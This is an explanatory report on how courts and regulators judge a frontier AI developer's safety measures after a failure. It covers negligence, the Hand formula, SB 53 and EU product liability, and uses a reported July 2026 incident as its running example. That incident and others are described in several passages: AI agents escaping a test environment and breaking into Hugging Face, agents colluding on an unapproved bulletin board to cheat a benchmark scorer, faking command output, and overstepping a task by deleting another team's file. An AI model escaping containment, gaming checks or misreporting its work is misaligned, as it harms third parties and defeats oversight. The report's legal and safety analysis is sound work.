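# Judging after a failure whether an AI developer's preventive safety measures were adequate

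## What is judged, who judges it, and on which documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. As precautions, it tests a model for dangerous abilities, confines it during the tests, monitors its behaviour and sometimes holds it back from release. When a model causes serious harm despite these precautions, somebody has to decide whether they were good enough. Courts and regulators have long made such judgments about drugs, aircraft and power stations, but they have little practice with frontier AI. The running example here is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026, but no court has ruled on the allegations.

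The outcome alone does not show whether a developer's precautions were adequate, because it also depends on luck and on how often the precautions were tested. Suppose one developer's models escape confinement in one test run out of 1,000, and another's in one out of ten. The first developer has about a 63 percent chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs, while the second has a 90 percent chance of no escape in a single run. Someone who looked only at the results would probably blame the more careful developer. In real cases nobody knows the failure rates, so the judge has to examine the developer's decisions and the information behind them.

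### Four questions

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains accusations of several kinds, and they need different evidence.

One question is whether the measures were adequate. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". To decide adequacy, a judge has to know what OpenAI knew, what else it could have done and what the alternatives would have cost.

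Whether the developer followed its own rules is a narrower question, and usually an easier one, because it only requires comparing the rule with the conduct. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each failure to comply can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody was harmed.

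The truth of the developer's public statements is also at issue. The attorney general calls OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misleading. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a part of the same act reproduced by Public.Law, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

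The last question is causation, or whether better measures would have prevented the harm. OpenAI has published some evidence on this. According to CyberScoop, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that a measure OpenAI already had would have helped, but the company ran the experiment itself, after the event, on a failure it already understood. OpenAI also explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the behaviour. A monitor tuned this way is useful for finding out what happened, but its success rate is poor evidence of what a monitor would have caught in July.

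Almost any combination of answers is possible. A developer can fully comply with weak rules, or break a strict rule and still have taken more care than its competitors. It can describe poor safeguards honestly. Poor safeguards may also have made no difference, if better ones would have failed too. The law attaches different consequences to each answer. A negligence claim fails unless the claimant wins on both adequacy and causation, while the SB 53 penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework depends on neither.

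Treating these questions as one also makes it hard to assess a defence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If so, that is somewhat relevant to whether OpenAI's measures were adequate, because what competitors do is some guide to what care was possible, but it is almost irrelevant to whether OpenAI followed its own policies or told the truth about them.

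### Who asks, and with what power

People who say an AI system injured them sue in civil court, where a jury typically decides the disputed facts, including whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge decides the law and which evidence the jury hears. The usual remedy is money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one such case, in which the plaintiff pleads negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition.

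A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public and can ask for more than compensation. California's is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, and pay civil penalties. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The office can also subpoena documents before it sues, as it did here. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the July incident. Florida has sued separately over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability (which does not depend on carelessness) and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

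California has no full AI regulator. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and the largest developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office reviews the incident reports and can pass them on, but it cannot issue fines. The public may not learn much, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

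Prosecutors can seek the heaviest penalties, but their cases are the hardest to prove because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, separately from the civil suit. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Once OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they also look at its compliance program, meaning the internal rules, training, monitoring and discipline it uses to try to prevent and detect wrongdoing.

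Shareholders can sue the directors, normally on the company's behalf. These suits concern whether the board made a real effort to oversee the risk, rather than whether a particular safeguard was adequate.

Finally, some investigators have no legal powers and see only what the developer agrees to show them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the July incident this way. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts and access to staff, and the investigators took no payment. The agreement limited them to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The result is valuable evidence about what the agents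 did, but it is not an independent finding on whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

### The documents

The developer wrote most of what any of these people will read.

The broadest document is the safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangers the developer tests for, which safeguards it applies and when it stops. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that they have since served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a current example, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, about six weeks before the break-in. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place (the residual risk) exceeds acceptable levels.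 It also undertakes to record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and this record would be among the first things a lawyer would want after an accident.

For the risk that a model gets around oversight, the framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the July incident as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The parties could therefore argue at length about whether the framework covered that model before they consider whether OpenAI complied with it.

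A safety case is narrower and, in principle, more demanding. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts, which their sketch of a case for an imaginary model illustrates:

- The objective is a stated level of safety: the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
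- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities.
- The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the system, and forecasts of how much its abilities could still improve.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. Once the model has improved beyond a set margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

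A safety case based on a developer's framework must show that the developer followed the framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. That explanation makes the safety case the document that bears most directly on adequacy. Few safety cases have been published so far. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's framework calls for them once a model reaches a critical level of capability.

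A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, outlines the company's reasons for releasing the model under its own policy. A system card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, in which a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outsiders took part in them. The law requires this report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so a purely internal model may have no card.

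Risk reports fill some of that gap. Anthropic says that a system card accompanies one release, whereas a risk report covers the company's models and safeguards together. It published a risk report in February 2026. According to Samadi, under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy these reports appear every three to six months, cover certain internal models as well as public ones, and need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Naming the approvers is useful after a failure because it shows who accepted the risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps the reports and has a section on external review.

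An incident log is the developer's running record of alerts, faults and responses. Outsiders seldom see it and instead get an account that the company put together later, such as the technical report on the July incident and the dated timeline that OpenAI published with it. Such timelines are easy to misread because they date events by when they happened, while a judgment of adequacy depends on when the developer learned of them. An entry for 26 May records what an agent did that day, but OpenAI's staff may have learned of it then, weeks later, or only during the investigation.

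Transcripts of the agents' own work are a newer kind of record, and they also need to be read with care. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, Greenblatt and the other investigators found that agents had deliberately faked command output, though all the fakes they saw were easy to spot.

Unlike published documents, internal messages are not written for outsiders. This makes them persuasive, and plaintiffs look for them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private suit over ChatGPT, relies on statements by insiders to allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. A candid remark can be the best evidence of what people believed at the time, but it can also be one irritated sentence among many thousands, and someone who reads only the complaint can't tell which it is.

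A compliance program, by contrast, is a set of working arrangements, and its paperwork shows only part of it. SB 53 requires large developers to have one part of such a program, a channel through which safety staff can report dangers anonymously. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates and, as a rule, share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. After a failure, those quarterly reports may show what the officers and directors were told and when.

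### Before, after, and who has to prove it

A judgment is ex ante if it comes before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post if it comes after. A board that reads a safety case and decides on a release judges ex ante, while courts, prosecutors and investigators who take up the matter after the harm judge ex post. Negligence law requires an ex post judge to apply an ex ante standard. Reasonable care is the level of precaution the law requires given what the developer knew or should have known at the time. This is hard to judge afterwards because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. When deciding causation, however, the judge may use everything anyone has learned since. An experiment run after the incident can therefore be proper evidence of what would have prevented the harm but a misleading guide to what the developer should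 have foreseen.

The burden of proof determines who has to persuade the judge, and how thoroughly. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher civil standard, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The burden can also shift during a case. Under SB 53's whistleblower protections, for example, a dismissed employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that retaliation for a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons.

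In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues write that the reader assumes the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. In court, after the harm, the claimant must ordinarily prove that the precautions were inadequate. A test that was never run can therefore weaken the developer's safety case before release and the claimant's case afterwards, even though the developer was the one who could have run it.

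Access to documents therefore matters a great deal. The California Attorney General pleads the case "on information and belief", without claiming first-hand knowledge of every fact. He alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

Anyone who has to reach a verdict needs to settle the legal test first, because it determines which of the four questions matter and whose knowledge counts. The next steps are to establish what the developer knew at each date and to correct for hindsight bias. A judge who weighs the failure itself before completing these steps is likely to count it twice. The compliance program, the board's oversight and the safety case each need a separate test. A developer writing safety documents today has to think through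 the same steps before any failure occurs, and has to decide how much of its risk analysis to write down and which promises it can keep.

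## Applying the test of reasonable care

In the United States, someone seeking compensation from an AI developer will usually start with negligence, the general rule that people must pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

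### Duty and damage

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used its products.

Financial loss and emotional distress are harder cases, because negligence law protects people against them only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a consumer. The consumer could sue a human salesman for fraud but cannot sue a model, and the developer had no duty to guard against a purely financial loss. He proposes that courts extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

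The victim of a break-in by AI agents might face the same problem. If the agents wreck the victim's servers, that is property damage, but if they copy some files and the victim's engineers spend a month rebuilding systems, the developer's lawyers will probably call the loss purely economic.

### How precisely the danger must be foreseeable

A developer is not liable for a danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But one can make almost any accident look foreseeable by describing it vaguely, or unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail, so liability can depend heavily on who chooses the description.

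Common-law courts generally require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not its details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. California's Supreme Court applied a similar test in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), after a car hit a man in a roadside telephone booth, requiring the general character of the event to be foreseeable but not its exact manner.

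The developer and a claimant might describe the July break-in differently. The developer might point to the details. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, set about fooling a benchmark's automatic scorer and exchanged over 70,000 messages about it on an unapproved bulletin board. Hardly anyone would have predicted that. A claimant would say that a model undergoing a hacking test got out and attacked somebody else's computers. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues published a scenario very close to the claimant's description, in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which exploits a flaw in the containment, escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable.

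Their article is good evidence that a careful developer could have foreseen this kind of danger two years before the incident, but much weaker evidence of how probable the developer should have thought it. The authors also warn that courts apply foreseeability flexibly, sometimes calling an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

### The Hand formula

To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court has to compare the precautions it took with those it could have taken. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent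 if

B < P × L

Suppose that pausing a test to repair its containment costs $2 million, and that an escape would do $100 million of damage. Pausing breaks even when the chance of an escape is 2 percent (2/100). At 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer should pause, but at 1 percent it is $1 million and the developer may carry on.

This assumes that the repair removes the whole risk. If it only halves the risk, the chance of an escape has to exceed 4 percent before the pause is worth its cost, because the benefit of a pause is the reduction in expected loss. Other precautions change the answer too. Say the chance of an escape is 3 percent, and $200,000 of extra monitoring would cut it to 1 percent. The monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $2 million, so the developer should buy it. After that, a pause could save at most another $1 million and would still cost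 $2 million. The developer could therefore defend its decision not to pause if it had installed the monitoring, but not otherwise.

P is hard to estimate. Two competent engineers might have given estimates for July that differed by a factor of ten, and people who already know about the accident tend to guess too high. Hand had written in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the three quantities are practically impossible to estimate numerically. American judges normally tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and do not give them the formula.

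Scholars also disagree about whether the formula is the right ideal. Richard Posner, who made it famous in the 1970s, thought that negligence law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Critics such as Richard Wright and Gregory Keating object that this treats a risk to strangers as if it were one of the company's own expenses. The formula has no term for who bears the loss, or for whether the victim stood to benefit from the activity. Some judges have agreed with the critics, at least for large risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground lost her case against the club because the risk was tiny. But Lord Reid would not consider how hard the precautions were, and said that if a club could not play there without creating a substantial risk to others, it should not play there at all.

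The formula is even harder to apply to catastrophes. If L is $1 trillion, a $2 million pause is worthwhile at a probability of one in 500,000, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of a new model that precisely. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court cannot collect more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages would not give the developer the right incentive either.

### Custom, standards and the developer's own rules

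Since the numbers are so uncertain, lawyers on both sides argue from what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs and standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company that did follow them has a useful but incomplete defence. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings, and most other tug owners did not supply radios either. Judge Hand found the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

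That possibility is serious in AI, where a handful of companies watch one another closely and are all in a hurry. Their common practice reflects much less experience of accidents than common practice in aviation does, for example. Some scholars, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like that for doctors. This could make custom more important, because accepted professional practice has traditionally set the standard in medical malpractice cases.

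Published technical standards have a similar role to custom. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, mostly describe how a company should organise its work on AI risk. Following them is some evidence of a sensible process but does little to show that a particular test environment was secure.

If a developer broke a statute meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Complying with the statute is usually necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, unless the legislature has decided otherwise.

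Courts differ on how to treat a company that breaks its own rule when the rule is stricter than the law. California's Supreme Court, in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), allowed a jury to consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted a breach of company policy as evidence of negligence after a truck without the required reversing alarm backed over a police officer. But Indiana's Supreme Court, in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), rejected an instruction that invited the jury to equate a company's rules with ordinary care, because a company may set itself a higher standard. New York's courts do not accept such a breach as evidence of negligence where the rule demands more than reasonable care.

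There is a good reason for each position. A written rule shows that the company had noticed the danger and believed it could afford the precaution, which is what a claimant needs to prove. But if every ambitious rule becomes the legal minimum for the company that wrote it, companies will write less ambitious rules. It is probably most sensible to treat a broken rule as evidence about P and B, and let the jury decide how much care was reasonable.

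### Comparing a developer with its competitors

A comparison with competitors could soon be based on public test data. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal reports that the rates at the other end of the ranking were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. If an agent with a 50 percent cheating rate did something similar to a paying customer, the customer's lawyer would point out that competitors had reduced the rate to below 1 percent.

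The developer could point out that the estimates are so imprecise that small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy.

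A more basic limit is that the tracker measures how models behave, while a negligence case concerns the developer's conduct. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July, has the best cheating score in December. That score does not indicate whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring for a different model were adequate in July. A fair comparison would use results available when the developer made its decision, and would cover its precautions as well as its model.

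Even a good comparison only shows how companies rank against each other. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. If the whole industry has the problem, an average developer may still have taken too little care, as the tug owner had.

### Causation

Courts usually test causation by replacing the careless act with a careful one, leaving everything else as it was, and considering whether the harm would still have happened. The claimant must show that it probably would not have. California juries are told that the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but in most cases this also requires that the harm would not have occurred without the conduct. The claimant must therefore show that the harm probably would not have happened if the same model had included the missing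 precaution, which is harder than showing that it would not have happened without the model.

After the July incident, OpenAI ran its models in ChatGPT's usual setup and measured a hundredfold improvement, but that may not have been enough to prevent the break-in. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in ten chance of attacking an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would lower each agent's chance to one in 1,000, and the chance that at least one of them attacked would still be about 70 percent. The one in ten figure is invented, and the calculation treats the agents as independent, which agents that trade messages are not. Still, an expert witness would have to address how the number of agents affects the overall risk.

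California's Assembly Bill 316, which Ramakrishnan lists among recent AI statutes, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system's autonomy relieves them of liability. A developer can still argue that its own conduct made no difference. Some victims will never bring a claim against the developer because they won't know that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password is stolen by a thief using an AI system.

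When another person misuses a model, the developer will say that the misuser caused the harm. Most courts now accept this only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies will often struggle to show that, because they have warned about misuse in their own publications. But judges can also decide, as a matter of policy, that the developer had no duty of care. American courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, and some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for shootings. Courts in different states could easily reach different answers for AI.

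If a determined misuser gets past a developer's safeguards, the question is whether better ones would have stopped them. Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds, which was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A claimant might argue that a developer with the higher rate should have achieved the lower one. If attempts are independent, the better safeguards would have had an 87 percent chance of withstanding ten attempts and a 49 percent chance of withstanding fifty. If causation must be more likely than not, the claimant would prove it for a misuser who would have stopped after ten attempts, but narrowly fail for one prepared to make fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers suspend suspicious accounts. Such a case could well depend on the logs of what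 the misuser actually tried.

The misuser might also have switched to another company's model. If that model would have given the same help, a strict counterfactual test clears the developer, and it would clear the other company too if the roles were reversed. Every company could then be careless without any of them being liable. Courts avoid this result when two causes operate together and either alone would have been enough. If two fires merge and burn down a house, for example, courts treat each fire as a cause. This rule does not obviously extend to a second model that the misuser never used.

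The case law partly supports the developer. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a company's electric wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company did not owe damages for his death. But the other potential cause of death in that case was an accident. A court may be less willing to excuse one careless developer because another was also careless. It should at least expect evidence that a specific model available at the time would have provided the same help, and that this person would have used it.

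### Where the first injury suits stand

Most of the early suits concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI companion chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, allowing the negligence claim and product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling established that such a claim is legally possible but did not decide whether the company had been careless. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle the case along with four related ones.

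*Raine v. OpenAI* is further from an answer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI has replied that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case among those coordinated before one judge in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 such cases in February. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four more private suits that followed in San Francisco in October.

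The rulings in these cases have so far been mostly procedural. In August the San Francisco judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side. In April a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself to proceed alongside the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The same month another judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). None of these orders decides whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

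Other suits raise foreseeability and causation more directly. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The dispute is again over whether a developer must foresee the details of a harm or only its kind. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this particular crime, but it could foresee that some users would plan violence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a pulmonary embolism. He will have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor soon enough to make a difference.

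### Whether negligence is the right test

Many scholars prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was. Others favour product liability, which mixes strict and fault-based rules for defective goods. Ramakrishnan defends negligence against both.

His main argument is that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but earns only part of the value the model creates, because the rest goes to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it would have a reason to make the lessons worse for everyone. It would also have a reason to make the model refuse ordinary questions about medicine doses, in case one user took an overdose. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its decision to provide the information was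 unjustified. In the Hand formula, this means that B includes what users would lose from a precaution as well as the developer's own costs.

The traditional reply, given by an English judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects which markets developers enter and what they let their models do there. He adds that fear of liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

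Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, worries that because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, a developer could take every precaution a court can identify and still expose the public to a large risk. Under negligence, the victims would bear that risk. Steven Shavell argued in a 1980 comparison of negligence and strict liability that courts examine how carefully a company carries out an activity, but seldom how much of it the company does. A developer that runs a risky test 1,000 times may therefore have to defend its containment but not the number of runs.

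Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing for publicly released models than for escapes during testing. His best examples involve users who benefit from a capability that a few others misuse, whereas Hugging Face got nothing from OpenAI's test. Courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but usually not after the dangerous thing has left the company's control. A model in a test environment is still under the developer's control. However, van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. Developers would also reply that safety tests benefit everybody and that strict liability might discourage testing.

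He objects to product liability mainly because of its scope. It usually depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would miss harm from internal use, stolen models and many open releases. This gap matters for the running example because OpenAI did not intend to release the July prototype. He also thinks product liability would draw a jury's attention to the finished product and its consumers, when the problem may be the developer's procedures and the victim may be a bystander. He accepts that negligence needs changes, including a rule that would let some claimants reach a jury on proof of a malfunction alone. He also accepts that liability after the fact can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

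### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer facing a product liability claim can often argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, or built a safer product, with the knowledge of the time. American states treat this state-of-the-art defence differently. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available. The defence is less useful in California if the claimant shows that a design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also unclear whether American courts will treat AI models as products. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software.

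The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

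This defence is much narrower than a defence of reasonable care. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a small developer cannot plead that it had no research team. It also covers the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its own model and keeps updating it must therefore account for what researchers discover after release.

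*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English decision under the previous directive, suggests that a court might read the defence strictly. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when the risk was known but no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court rejected the defence because the producers knew about the risk, even though they could not detect it in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm probably could not rely on being unable to predict which conversation would go wrong. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, however, because only natural persons can.

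## Applying AI safety statutes, consumer protection law and public nuisance

After a failure, a regulator can enforce the new statutes on frontier AI, or older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, without an injured claimant. None of these laws uses the test of reasonable care exactly as negligence law does, so a developer can win a negligence case and lose a case under one of these laws on the same facts, or the reverse.

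### California's SB 53

To collect a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove that a large developer failed to publish or submit a required document, failed to report an incident, made a prohibited false statement, or failed to comply with its own safety framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million, but the act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer promises to monitor its agents and the monitor is off for a month, a court could count one violation for the whole month or one for each day.

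As enacted, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the act sets no minimum. Staff of a California Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft set no particular standards for these plans. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) point out in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the legislature also removed independent safety audits from the bill.

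A developer could therefore set its thresholds so high that no current model reaches them and still comply with this part of the act, as long as it publishes that policy and follows it. It can also weaken the policy later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. After a failure, the attorney general has to establish which version was in force when it happened.

A breach is easier to prove when the developer's promise is specific. If the framework requires continuous human monitoring of every hacking test, the attorney general should be able to tell from the logs whether anybody was watching. If it requires only "appropriate" monitoring, the attorney general will need experts to explain what was appropriate, and the case becomes a dispute about adequacy again.

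The exception to the ban on false statements protects a developer only if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a chief executive announces that monitors cover all internal agents, and believes it, although engineers have reported that one group of machines has no monitor. The statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable, because the company had the means to check it. If the monitors did cover every agent that day and one broke down a month later, the statement was true when the executive made it. The act does not specify who must prove the exception, but California courts usually place the burden on the party relying on an exception.

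SB 53 gives "catastrophic risk" a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
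- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The act would therefore not normally cover, for example, a false promise about how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, even if many families relied on it.

### Why the July incident escaped California's reporting duty

OpenAI reported the July break-in to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from a legal research institute. California apparently had no right to the same report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, wrote that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

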